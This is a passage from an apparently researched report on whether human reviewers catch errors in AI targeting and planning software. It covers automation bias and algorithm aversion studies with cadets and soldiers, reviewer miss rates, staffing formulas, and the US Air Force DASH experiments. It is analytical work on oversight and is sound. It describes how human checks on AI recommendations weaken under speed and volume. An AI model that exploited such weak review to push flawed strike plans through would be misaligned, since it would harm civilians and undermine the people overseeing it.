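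The researchers also looked for changes in how people solved the problem. They counted three common sequences of actions, which together made up about 85% of what participants did on the screen. One sequence was browsing the missiles, evaluating one and selecting it. None of the three became significantly more or less common under pressure, but with only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

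Time pressure may not be the only reason for the extra requests for help. Someone whose plan has just become obsolete has a reason to ask the computer for a new one, even with an hour to spare. Boussemart and colleagues found no significant difference between the two runs in the first three and a half minutes, so it is unlikely that one scenario was harder. But that check can't separate the effect of having 90 seconds from the effect of having to start again. A third run with reversed priorities and plenty of time could have separated them.

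Some participants said afterwards that they had refused to use the computer because they didn't know its algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The experimenters had the impression that these people struggled most when the priorities changed. Their refusal was algorithm aversion in cases where the computer would have done better. Several participants realised later that they should have asked for a new plan after the message, but said they had been under too much pressure to think straight.

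The best result in the run with new orders came from a participant who trusted the algorithm, had it make a new plan and then reassigned two missiles. This is a single case, but it shows how a person can accept most of a machine's plan and still improve it. The computer never assigned an unsuitable missile in this task, so the experiment can't show how much harm the extra reliance would do if the computer sometimes made a serious mistake.

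### Wrong advice about artillery and ice

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied imperfect advice in 2007 with a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, in which participants decide which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should fire. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) tested 100 young adults on a task of this kind in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. A map showed three enemy units, six artillery units, three battalions that could not be chosen to fire, and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to use rules about distance to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the right artillery unit to engage it. The computer recommended a pair, such as E2-A3, and an "Information" button displayed the distances behind it.

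Participants chose correctly about 83% of the time without help, about 94% with an aid that was always right, and between 88% and 90% with an aid that was right on 80% of trials. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone did the unaided trials first.

Participants were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. If they did as well with the imperfect aid's correct recommendations as they had with the perfect aid, their overall scores imply an accuracy of roughly 64% to 74% when the advice was wrong, well below the 83% they managed without an aid.

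Participants also took longer when the advice was wrong, unlike the students in the Tomahawk experiment, so some of them probably noticed a conflict. The researchers had selected two groups with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. The group that checked the recommendations more often was both more accurate and faster when the advice was wrong, so checking need not be slow if the evidence is one click away.

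This experiment had no condition with a filtered list. *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) came closer. It used a simulated taxi-dispatching task to compare an aid that organised information with two aids that took over more of the decision. Textor was looking for the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps more when it works and does more damage when it fails. Wrong advice reduced performance among both younger and older adults, but only when the workload was low. Textor also describes a 2016 experiment by Pak and colleagues in which wrong advice did not reduce older adults' performance. The harm from a wrong recommendation therefore varies from task to task, and a low workload does not guarantee careful checking.

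A study of aircraft icing compared information with recommendations more directly. Ice on an aircraft's wings calls for a different response from ice on its tailplane, and pilots can find it hard to tell which kind they have. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, assigned 27 pilots to three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended how to respond.

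Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, which Sarter co-wrote, report that the aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so the pilots had some evidence apart from the display. They put the stall rate at 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures do not separate the two displays, but wrong information from either one left pilots worse off than having no aid. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display, and also when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

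If those stall rates apply throughout, an aid that is right 70% of the time produces an average stall rate of about 39%, compared with 30% for pilots flying without one. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate. The artillery aid was right slightly less often than 83% of the time but was still associated with better decisions overall, because its wrong advice did less damage. The reliability needed to make a recommendation safe to show therefore depends on how much damage wrong advice does.

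### When speed justifies a recommendation

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid can be assumed to be perfectly reliable. A headquarters that took this literally would never use a ranking, because no targeting software is perfect. Bragg and colleagues drew the more practical conclusion from the same experiment that a command display might be better when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even if the advice is sometimes wrong, and a status display might be better when there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences.

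A strike can be urgent and also do great harm if it is wrong, so the time a ranked list saves has to be weighed against that harm. Suppose the Tomahawk controller needs 60 seconds to choose from a filtered list and 30 seconds to choose from a ranked one. The controller has six minutes to decide on missile B, so it can arrive in time with either list. But if only 40 seconds remained, a controller with a filtered list would miss the deadline.

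If the ranking is right 80% of the time, simply following it is better than missing the deadline as long as a wrong choice does less than four times as much harm as a right choice does good. Using up a missile that someone wanted to keep in reserve might well meet that condition, but bombing a furniture shop would not.

Small time savings also add up over a large plan. Saving 30 seconds on each of 40 pairings frees 20 minutes, enough for four careful five-minute checks. A headquarters that let software rank the available aircraft, and used the time saved to check the oldest target records, might catch more errors than one whose staff compared every aircraft themselves. This is the best argument against always choosing the lower level of automation, but it holds only if the staff use the saved time for checking.

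Showing status instead of commands would not have prevented the mistake in pairing 17, because the wrong label, "ammunition store", is status information. Pilots in the icing study also did worse than unaided pilots when a status display showed the wrong location for the ice.

Designers can also compromise between a bare ranking and no ranking by adding information about how reliable the recommendation is. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants redirected intelligence and surveillance assets with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Showing them the mission factors that affected the aid's reliability recovered some of the performance lost to imperfect advice. McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* studied a different addition, a continually updated measure of the system's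 confidence.

For the Tomahawk controller, the equivalent would be a note beside missile A that reads "reserved until 12:40". Software can add the note only if somebody has entered the reservation in a form the software can match to the missile. If the instruction arrives by radio or as ordinary text, the controller has to connect it to missile A without the software's help. A filtered list at least doesn't put a black circle next to that missile.

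## How often military reviewers accept wrong advice and reject right advice

The retargeting and artillery experiments tested mostly students and other young adults. In several newer studies, cadets, trainee officers or serving soldiers made a military decision with advice from an AI, or from something that looked like one. One found little automation bias, one found an aversion to machines and one found no effect. A similar experiment on civilians found that most people deferred to random advice. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

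### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues' 2026 paper makes the most direct comparison between soldiers and civilians. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point completed a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same survey in 2022. To match the cadets, they used only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

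Respondents used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, respondents gave an answer, received advice from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the survey described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

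The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). A statistical model in the same paper gives rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it.

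The model's rates are about twice as high mainly because it leaves out trials with right advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had wrong advice. Twenty errors in 258 trials is 7.8%, close to the model's 8.3%. The same calculation for civilians gives 143 errors in 796 trials, or 18.0%, against the model's 18.2%. Anyone setting up a review should use the higher pair, because the lower pair would fall if the AI were wrong less often, even if people followed its wrong advice just as readily.

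Even the 8.3% is not a miss rate, because it counts only people who changed their minds. There are four possible situations:

| First answer | AI's advice | Respondent keeps the answer | Respondent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correct use of the advice |
| Right | Right | Agreement | Loss of a right answer |
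| Wrong | Wrong | Shared mistake | Lucky correction |

This study doesn't count it as automation bias when wrong advice matches a mistake the cadet had already made, but in a headquarters the bad pairing would still be approved. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the main rounds were equally accurate, such matches would have occurred in about 23% of the cases with wrong advice. With the 8% who switched included, the cadets' final answers would have agreed with wrong advice about 31% of the time.

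The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, which might explain part of the gap between the groups, but the cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, and they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree. But in the model, neither background in AI nor trust in it significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

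A model of this kind could miss a relationship that rises and then levels off. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports such a relationship in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the 702 civilians came. People with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion, those with a little background were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. Their measure of background combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience, such as whether the person could program. Only 25 of the 9,000 got the quiz right, so the group with the most background consisted more of people who had used AI and read about it than of experts. If the pattern holds for soldiers, an officer who has had one short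 briefing on the software could be more prone to bias than one who has had none.

The cadets were influenced more by how well tested the adviser was said to be than by whether it was a machine. They switched answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey called the adviser extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, because the experimenters had randomised the advice in both cases. The cadets couldn't have known this, and testing should normally be a reason to trust an adviser. But a single sentence about testing, which a supplier could write about any product, nearly doubled how often they switched answers.

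### How much right advice they rejected

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. Both percentages are probably far too high.

The paper says this analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Advice that is right at random half the time should contradict about half of all first answers, however accurate the respondent is. The civilians had about 702 × 5 × 0.45, or 1,580, easy trials with AI advice, so about 790 should have involved a contradiction. The paper reports 1,592, which is close to the total. The cadets' 516 trials are also close to their total of about 519. The paper therefore seems to have included people who already agreed with the AI and classified them as averse because they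 didn't change their answer.

This is an inference from the totals, but the alternative is hard to believe because the cadets should have received right advice in about 258 trials, so 229 cases of aversion would mean they rejected 89% of it. They were right in 77% of practice rounds, so they would usually have had nothing to change.

If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, the cadet already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 229 cases. The other 30 or so were real rejections, out of 59 trials in which the cadet was wrong and the AI was right. Rejecting half of the useful corrections would still be a serious problem, but this rough estimate depends heavily on the practice score, which the cadets earned without a time limit. Kahn and colleagues also point out that keeping an answer doesn't prove distrust of the machine, because the respondent may just have felt sure of it.

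### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The largest of these military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion.

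*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the added detail was three points of source data for each strike.

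Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions any recommendation that the researchers knew to be wrong. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, doesn't mention any either. It describes a comparison of intelligence from AI with intelligence from human analysts. Such a comparison shows whose advice soldiers prefer, but without known errors it can't show how many errors soldiers miss.

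Approval rates alone don't show whether distrust of software improves a review. Suppose soldiers approve 70 of 100 strikes when an analyst proposes them, and 60 of the same 100 when software does. The ten extra rejections could all be flawed strikes, which a review is meant to stop, or they could all be sound, in which case distrust has only lost the headquarters ten targets.

Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias. In this kind of comparison, that means the soldiers didn't defer to software more than to people. Soldiers who approved everything from both sources without reading it would produce the same result.

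The explanation result has the same weakness. According to the abstract, the added features led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, but a smaller gap is an improvement only if the additional strikes that soldiers approved were sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. Source data could help with the warehouse in pairing 17 if it included the date of the target record. Greater caution about collateral damage would not help, because the plan's estimate of civilian harm there was too low.

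Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations", but it is still good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) included wrong advice in their study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, and participants often followed it. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people from a university sample and 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, eight images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians.

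A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, no matter who was right. Its introduction had included a warning that it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had reminded participants that errors could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. The accuracy of their identifications fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. If first answers in the first experiment were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, participants gave up about 53% of their right answers. By a similar rough estimate, the West Point cadets gave up about 10%.

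Much of the difference probably comes from whether people could check the advice. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone participants had only their memory of an image shown for less than a second. The drone participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average. In the first experiment, those who deferred to the robot had started at 49, and those who kept their answers had started at 66. Taking a second opinion is reasonable for someone who is half guessing. Holbrook and colleagues respond that participants might have been expected to grow suspicious of a robot that admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But nobody told the participants whether any answer was right, so they had no direct evidence of how unreliable the robot was.

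The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show that people gave way because the adviser was a machine. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. But a commander who sees the words "ammunition store" on a plan and has no imagery to look at is in a similar position to the participants, and may defer to the software as readily as they did, for the same reason.

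Participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round. The robot's advice could therefore dissuade them from a strike more easily than persuade them to make one, although it often did both.

### Labels that made no difference

In an Australian experiment, the AI's contribution had no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached or walked past friendly soldiers. The trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those vision software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

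The labels, right or wrong, did not significantly change how often the trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw, perhaps because the experimenters had warned them that labels could be wrong. The warning is unlikely to fully explain this, since the students in the 1999 flight-monitoring experiment had a similar warning and still followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives. Those students were busy steering, while the trainee officers only had to watch the clip.

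The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. For correct labels on the sharper clips of one scenario, the 95% interval ranges from about 28% lower odds of a correct decision to more than triple the odds, compared with the average across all labelling conditions.

In the other scenario, a person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates imply that trainees decided correctly in about 93% of the sharper clips with a rifle but only about 29% of those with a camera. In the rest of those camera clips, they shot someone they should have spared, so a label reading "camera" should have helped. The published results don't separate the effect of labels in those clips, but correct labels brought no significant improvement overall.

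Algorithm aversion is the safer failing when the machine recommends a strike, because a commander who rejects a sound strike usually loses only a target. But when the machine correctly labels something as a camera or a civilian aircraft, overriding or overlooking the label can kill people, as in the Vincennes shootdown.

An overall rate of rejected advice can hide the most dangerous cases, so an auditor should count rejections of sound strike recommendations separately from overrides of sound warnings.

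### Short surveys and long shifts

The cadets made ten decisions in about 12 minutes and, on average, received wrong advice on between four and five of them. A reviewer whose software gets 2% of pairings wrong would have to look at about 220 pairings to encounter as many errors, and might go days without encountering one. People tend to check less when a machine is consistently right, and the cadets had little chance to develop that habit in a short survey with so much wrong advice.

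Survey participants also have only one task. An officer on a long shift has messages to answer and another plan to review, and may be short of sleep. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing an engagement plan sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one.

Some differences work in the other direction. Officers who use a system for months can learn where it fails, which is not possible in 12 minutes. They also know that a mistake can kill real people, and *Black Box Warfare* suggests that high stakes may make soldiers more wary of software. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

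The surveys probably understate how often a tired reviewer would accept a rare error. They are even less informative about omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't detect these, because respondents could correct an answer only if they had received advice. The test would not cover a launcher that the software never flagged.

### Why a better machine may not help in proportion

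The share of plans that are flawed and still get approved is the machine's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. If the miss rate rises as the machine improves, the increase can cancel much of the gain. The table gives four made-up cases.

| Machine's error rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Flawed plans per 100 | Caught | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 4% | 60% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
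| 2% | 80% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If software gets 10% of plans wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, the reviewer approves two flawed plans per hundred. If new software gets only 2% wrong but the reviewer now misses 80% of the errors, the reviewer approves 1.6. An 80% drop in software errors therefore reduces the number of flawed plans approved by only 20%. If the new software instead gets 4% wrong and the reviewer misses 60%, the reviewer approves 2.4 flawed plans per hundred, more than with the old software.

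This effect has a limit because reviewers can't miss more than 100% of the errors. If software gets 2% of plans wrong or fewer, reviewers can't approve more than two wrong plans per hundred, even if they read none of them, so the result can't be worse than in the first row. It can be worse if the software's error rate is between 2% and 10%.

None of the military experiments described here measured how the miss rate changes with the machine's accuracy, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown. But even a conscientious reviewer would plausibly miss a larger share of flawed plans as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 10% of the software's plans are flawed, the reviewer correctly rejects eight plans in every 100 and mistakenly rejects nine, so almost half of the objections are right. If only 2% are flawed,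 the reviewer correctly rejects 1.6 and mistakenly rejects 9.8, so only about one objection in seven is right. Most people would then start objecting less, and their superiors would probably welcome the change.

Better software may also lead a headquarters to approve many more strikes. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If reviewers wrongly approve two in every 100 of the human-found targets, they make two mistakes a year. At a lower rate of 1.6 in every 100, they would make about 290 a year with the AI system's targets.

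The last row of the table shows that if reviewers stayed as careful as before, only 0.4 flawed plans per hundred would get through, a quarter as many as if they missed 80% of the flawed plans. Auditors therefore can't rely on a miss rate measured on the old software and have to measure it again after each major upgrade.

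## How many plans a reviewer can check, and how fast

A reviewer who catches most errors in 10 minutes may catch few in 20 seconds. A headquarters therefore has to decide how long a review should take and then work out how many reviewers that requires. If it fixes only the number of reviewers, the rate at which the software produces plans will determine how long each review lasts.

### The staffing formula

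A reviewer seat is a post that somebody has to fill around the clock. The number of seats follows from the flow of plans and the length of a review:

seats = plans per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60 ÷ share of time a reviewer can be busy

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, and each needs its own approval. At ten minutes per target, each hour's targets take about seven hours to review. If reviewers can spend 70% of their time reviewing, the headquarters needs about ten on duty at all times, or 30 people across three shifts. At 20 seconds per target, all 1,000 reviews take less than six person-hours.

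| Time per target | Checks that fit | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Read the target, weapon, time and any warning on the approval screen | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | Open the target record, look at one recent image, check the current no-strike list | 33 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | Compare several images, question the estimate of civilian harm, check the weapon against the weather, phone an analyst | 167 | 10 |

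The middle column is a rough guide, since a badly arranged screen can turn a 20-second check into a two-minute one. In 20 seconds, about as long as some approvals in Gaza reportedly took, a reviewer could catch the problem with the warehouse in pairing 17 only if the screen showed the target record's date. In two minutes, the reviewer can look at one recent image, but an empty warehouse and a furniture shop can look the same from above. In ten minutes, the reviewer can look for delivery vans in several images and ask whether anyone has confirmed the ammunition store since the record's date.

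The 70% limit comes from research on missile controllers, whose performance declined when they were busier than that. Reviewers also need slack because plans arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is the review time multiplied by the fraction of time the reviewer is busy and divided by the fraction idle. With ten-minute reviews, that is 23 minutes if the reviewer is busy 70% of the time and 90 minutes at 90%. If ten reviewers share one list and are each busy 70% of the time, the average wait is under a minute because somebody is usually free.

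An auditor can also use the formula in reverse to find the longest average review a given staff could have managed. Two seats handling 1,000 targets a day have about two minutes for each. If the log lists all 1,000 approvals under one seat, the reviews averaged at most 86 seconds, even if work at that seat never paused all day.

### Where controllers broke down

After their test on paper, Cummings and Guerlain turned the Tomahawk controller's job into a computer simulation. Forty-two US Navy personnel used it to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them as the situation changed. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures. The 70% limit also comes from this work. It is a reasonable starting point for a review cell, although the work did not study people checking strike plans.

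The simulation also revealed a problem that the experiment was not designed to study, described in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004). Participants received questions through a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, and the time they took to answer served as a measure of workload. Many answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting, even though the experimenters repeatedly told them that chat was their least important task.

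Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the system notified them of a retargeting problem. These people had lower performance scores (correlation −0.29, p = 0.008), though the correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The score depended partly on decision time, so anyone who finished a message first could lose points for the delay even if their decision was right. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory.

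Cummings also cites research in which messages were less disruptive when they were held until people had finished a key task. Messages relevant to the task disrupted people less than irrelevant ones. A headquarters could hold routine chat until a reviewer closes a plan, but let through anything about the plan on the screen. Blocking all messages would be a mistake, because a message may be the only sign that a target has changed.

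Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested what happens when such changes come quickly. Twelve participants, a mix of students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking targets on a fixed schedule. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

| Level | Help from the software |
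|---|---|
| 1 | A text table of times and targets |
| 2 | The same information on a coloured timeline |
| 4 | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and a recommended change to the schedule |
| 6 | The timeline, with the software arming and firing unless the person vetoed it |

Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events, such as new targets or threats, and one with 13, some of which arrived in clusters within a minute. Participants coped with seven events at every level of automation. With 13, their performance scores were significantly lower (p = 0.001).

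They also attacked cancelled targets more often, seven times in the busy sessions and once in the quiet ones. Superiors announced cancellations by chat, so a participant who missed the message could still destroy the target. Each participant nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the rate rose from about 4% to 19%. The numbers are small, but the mistake is close to the one a hurried reviewer would make by approving a target after someone had moved it to the no-strike list.

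At level 4, the software's help seems to have added to participants' workload. They could ask for later strike times, and the software recommended this when it predicted a busy period. They made so many requests that they had less time for the drones. Under stress, they also treated a possible clash 15 minutes away as if it were as certain as one in the next five minutes. Level 4 had the worst scores in the busy session, but each level had only three people, so one or two weak performers could have had a large effect.

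One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. An overloaded reviewer might also do better to check some plans properly and leave the rest, provided those can't proceed without approval.

Dividing the available time by the length of each task also overestimates how much one person can supervise. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found that most of the drones' waiting time came from operators losing track of the situation. According to *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, counting such waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The reduction was still 36% when the software acted unless the operator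 vetoed it. Reviewers also need time to reorient themselves between plans. If that adds three minutes to each ten-minute review, the 1,000-target case needs 13 seats instead of ten.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Its experiments in Las Vegas are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). A later version, MASH, combined several tools. Software companies and a military team built or adapted the tools during each two-week event.

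| Experiment | What the software proposed | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Possible actions against or in support of a unit | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Weapons for an identified target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Courses of action, with routes and supporting forces | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
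| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No percentage reported |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 1, in which battle managers worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. They produced three times as many valid solutions with the software. Because the unaided run came first, practice may have contributed to the gain.

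DASH 2 most closely resembles the weapon-pairing step of an engagement plan. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and officials said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

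Checking 6,000 solutions for two minutes each would take 200 person-hours, but nobody needs to check them all. The tools ranked their recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and a commander would normally carry out only one solution per problem. Spending ten minutes on the top recommendation for each of 20 problems an hour takes about five review seats. The most useful quality figure would be the share of top recommendations that were valid, because a tool whose solutions were 70% valid on average could still rank an invalid one first every time. The Air Force did not report that share.

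Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more cautious about the plans' quality than the official announcement was. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in about 16 minutes. But not all of the machine's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. To catch that error, a reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and check the weather, which would be hard to do in 20 seconds unless the screen showed both.

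Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3 the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action "viable" and tactically valid, against 48% of those that people wrote. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He said that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, and that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand so that its software could read them. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

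The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, so a headquarters that bought one of the others might get a lower figure. The test could not fully cover the kind of mistake Claude had described, because the simulation didn't fully include weather. Staff announced weather effects such as airfield closures manually.

The operators' 48% matters for review as well as planning. Someone who doesn't know what a Navy ship or a satellite can do will struggle to plan with one and may not notice when the software has used one wrongly. A staff sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Air Force battle managers may therefore need help from someone who knows the equipment, even though checking a plan is often easier than writing one.

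MASH then linked the three kinds of tool. If each of three steps is valid 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the sequence is valid only 73% of the time. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who looked for weaknesses in the software's logic and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve a tool, but the operators were not independent judges of the software after spending two weeks helping to fix it.

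None of the published results from these experiments includes a miss rate. The DASH 2 researchers compared teams with and without software on speed, quantity and quality, and collected data on workload and teamwork, but did not report how often operators accepted an invalid recommendation. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes another DASH experiment in which the rules of engagement changed in real time. Software monitored the operators' process during each run, but Henley gives no figures on errors caught or missed.

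The Air Force could probably calculate a miss rate without running another experiment, because it has already judged which recommendations were valid. If it also recorded which ones the operators accepted, it could count how many of those were invalid.

### Does speed free time for judgement?

The services argue that faster software gives people more time for the decisions that need them. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* quotes Colonel Jonathan Zall, who says AI frees operators for high-level decisions "that require moral judgement". A Canadian captain who took part in DASH 3 made a similar point about "the human aspects of warfare". The argument makes sense if the number of plans stays about the same. A planner who used to spend 19 minutes drafting a plan and now gets one in a minute has 18 minutes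 left to check it.

But the number of plans may not stay the same. At MASH, Captain Adam Sochia said that a task used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool the team could do five or six in that time. That leaves about ten minutes for each task, including everything the team still does by hand. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the software let battle managers focus on strategic decisions, but in Sochia's example the team used the saved time to complete more tasks.

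If a staff used to spend 19 minutes drafting each plan and now spends ten minutes reviewing each one, it can handle at most 1.9 times as many plans. If output rises 5.5 times with the same staff, each plan gets about three and a half minutes. The software would still save labour, but the staff would not have time for a ten-minute review of each plan.

Some of the 19 minutes also served as checking, since a planner who has to open the target record to draft a strike may notice a problem. A fair comparison would set the total time people used to spend learning about a target against the total time they spend now.

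Cummings and Mitchell's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people with spare time will check more carefully just because they have it. Participants at level 6, where the software armed and fired the weapons, had less to do and scored highest on questions about the current situation, though the difference in scores between levels was only marginally significant. They were no better at predicting what would happen next. They also wrongly destroyed more targets than participants at levels 2 and 4, but that difference was not statistically significant.

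Time pressure can make reviewers rely more on the computer. In the Tomahawk planning experiment, people with 90 seconds left to revise a plan asked it for help more often. Too little work is also a risk, since Cummings notes that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness. The single reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets would be busy less than a quarter of the time. The spare hours would not improve accuracy unless the headquarters required longer checks.

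### When plans arrive faster than people can check them

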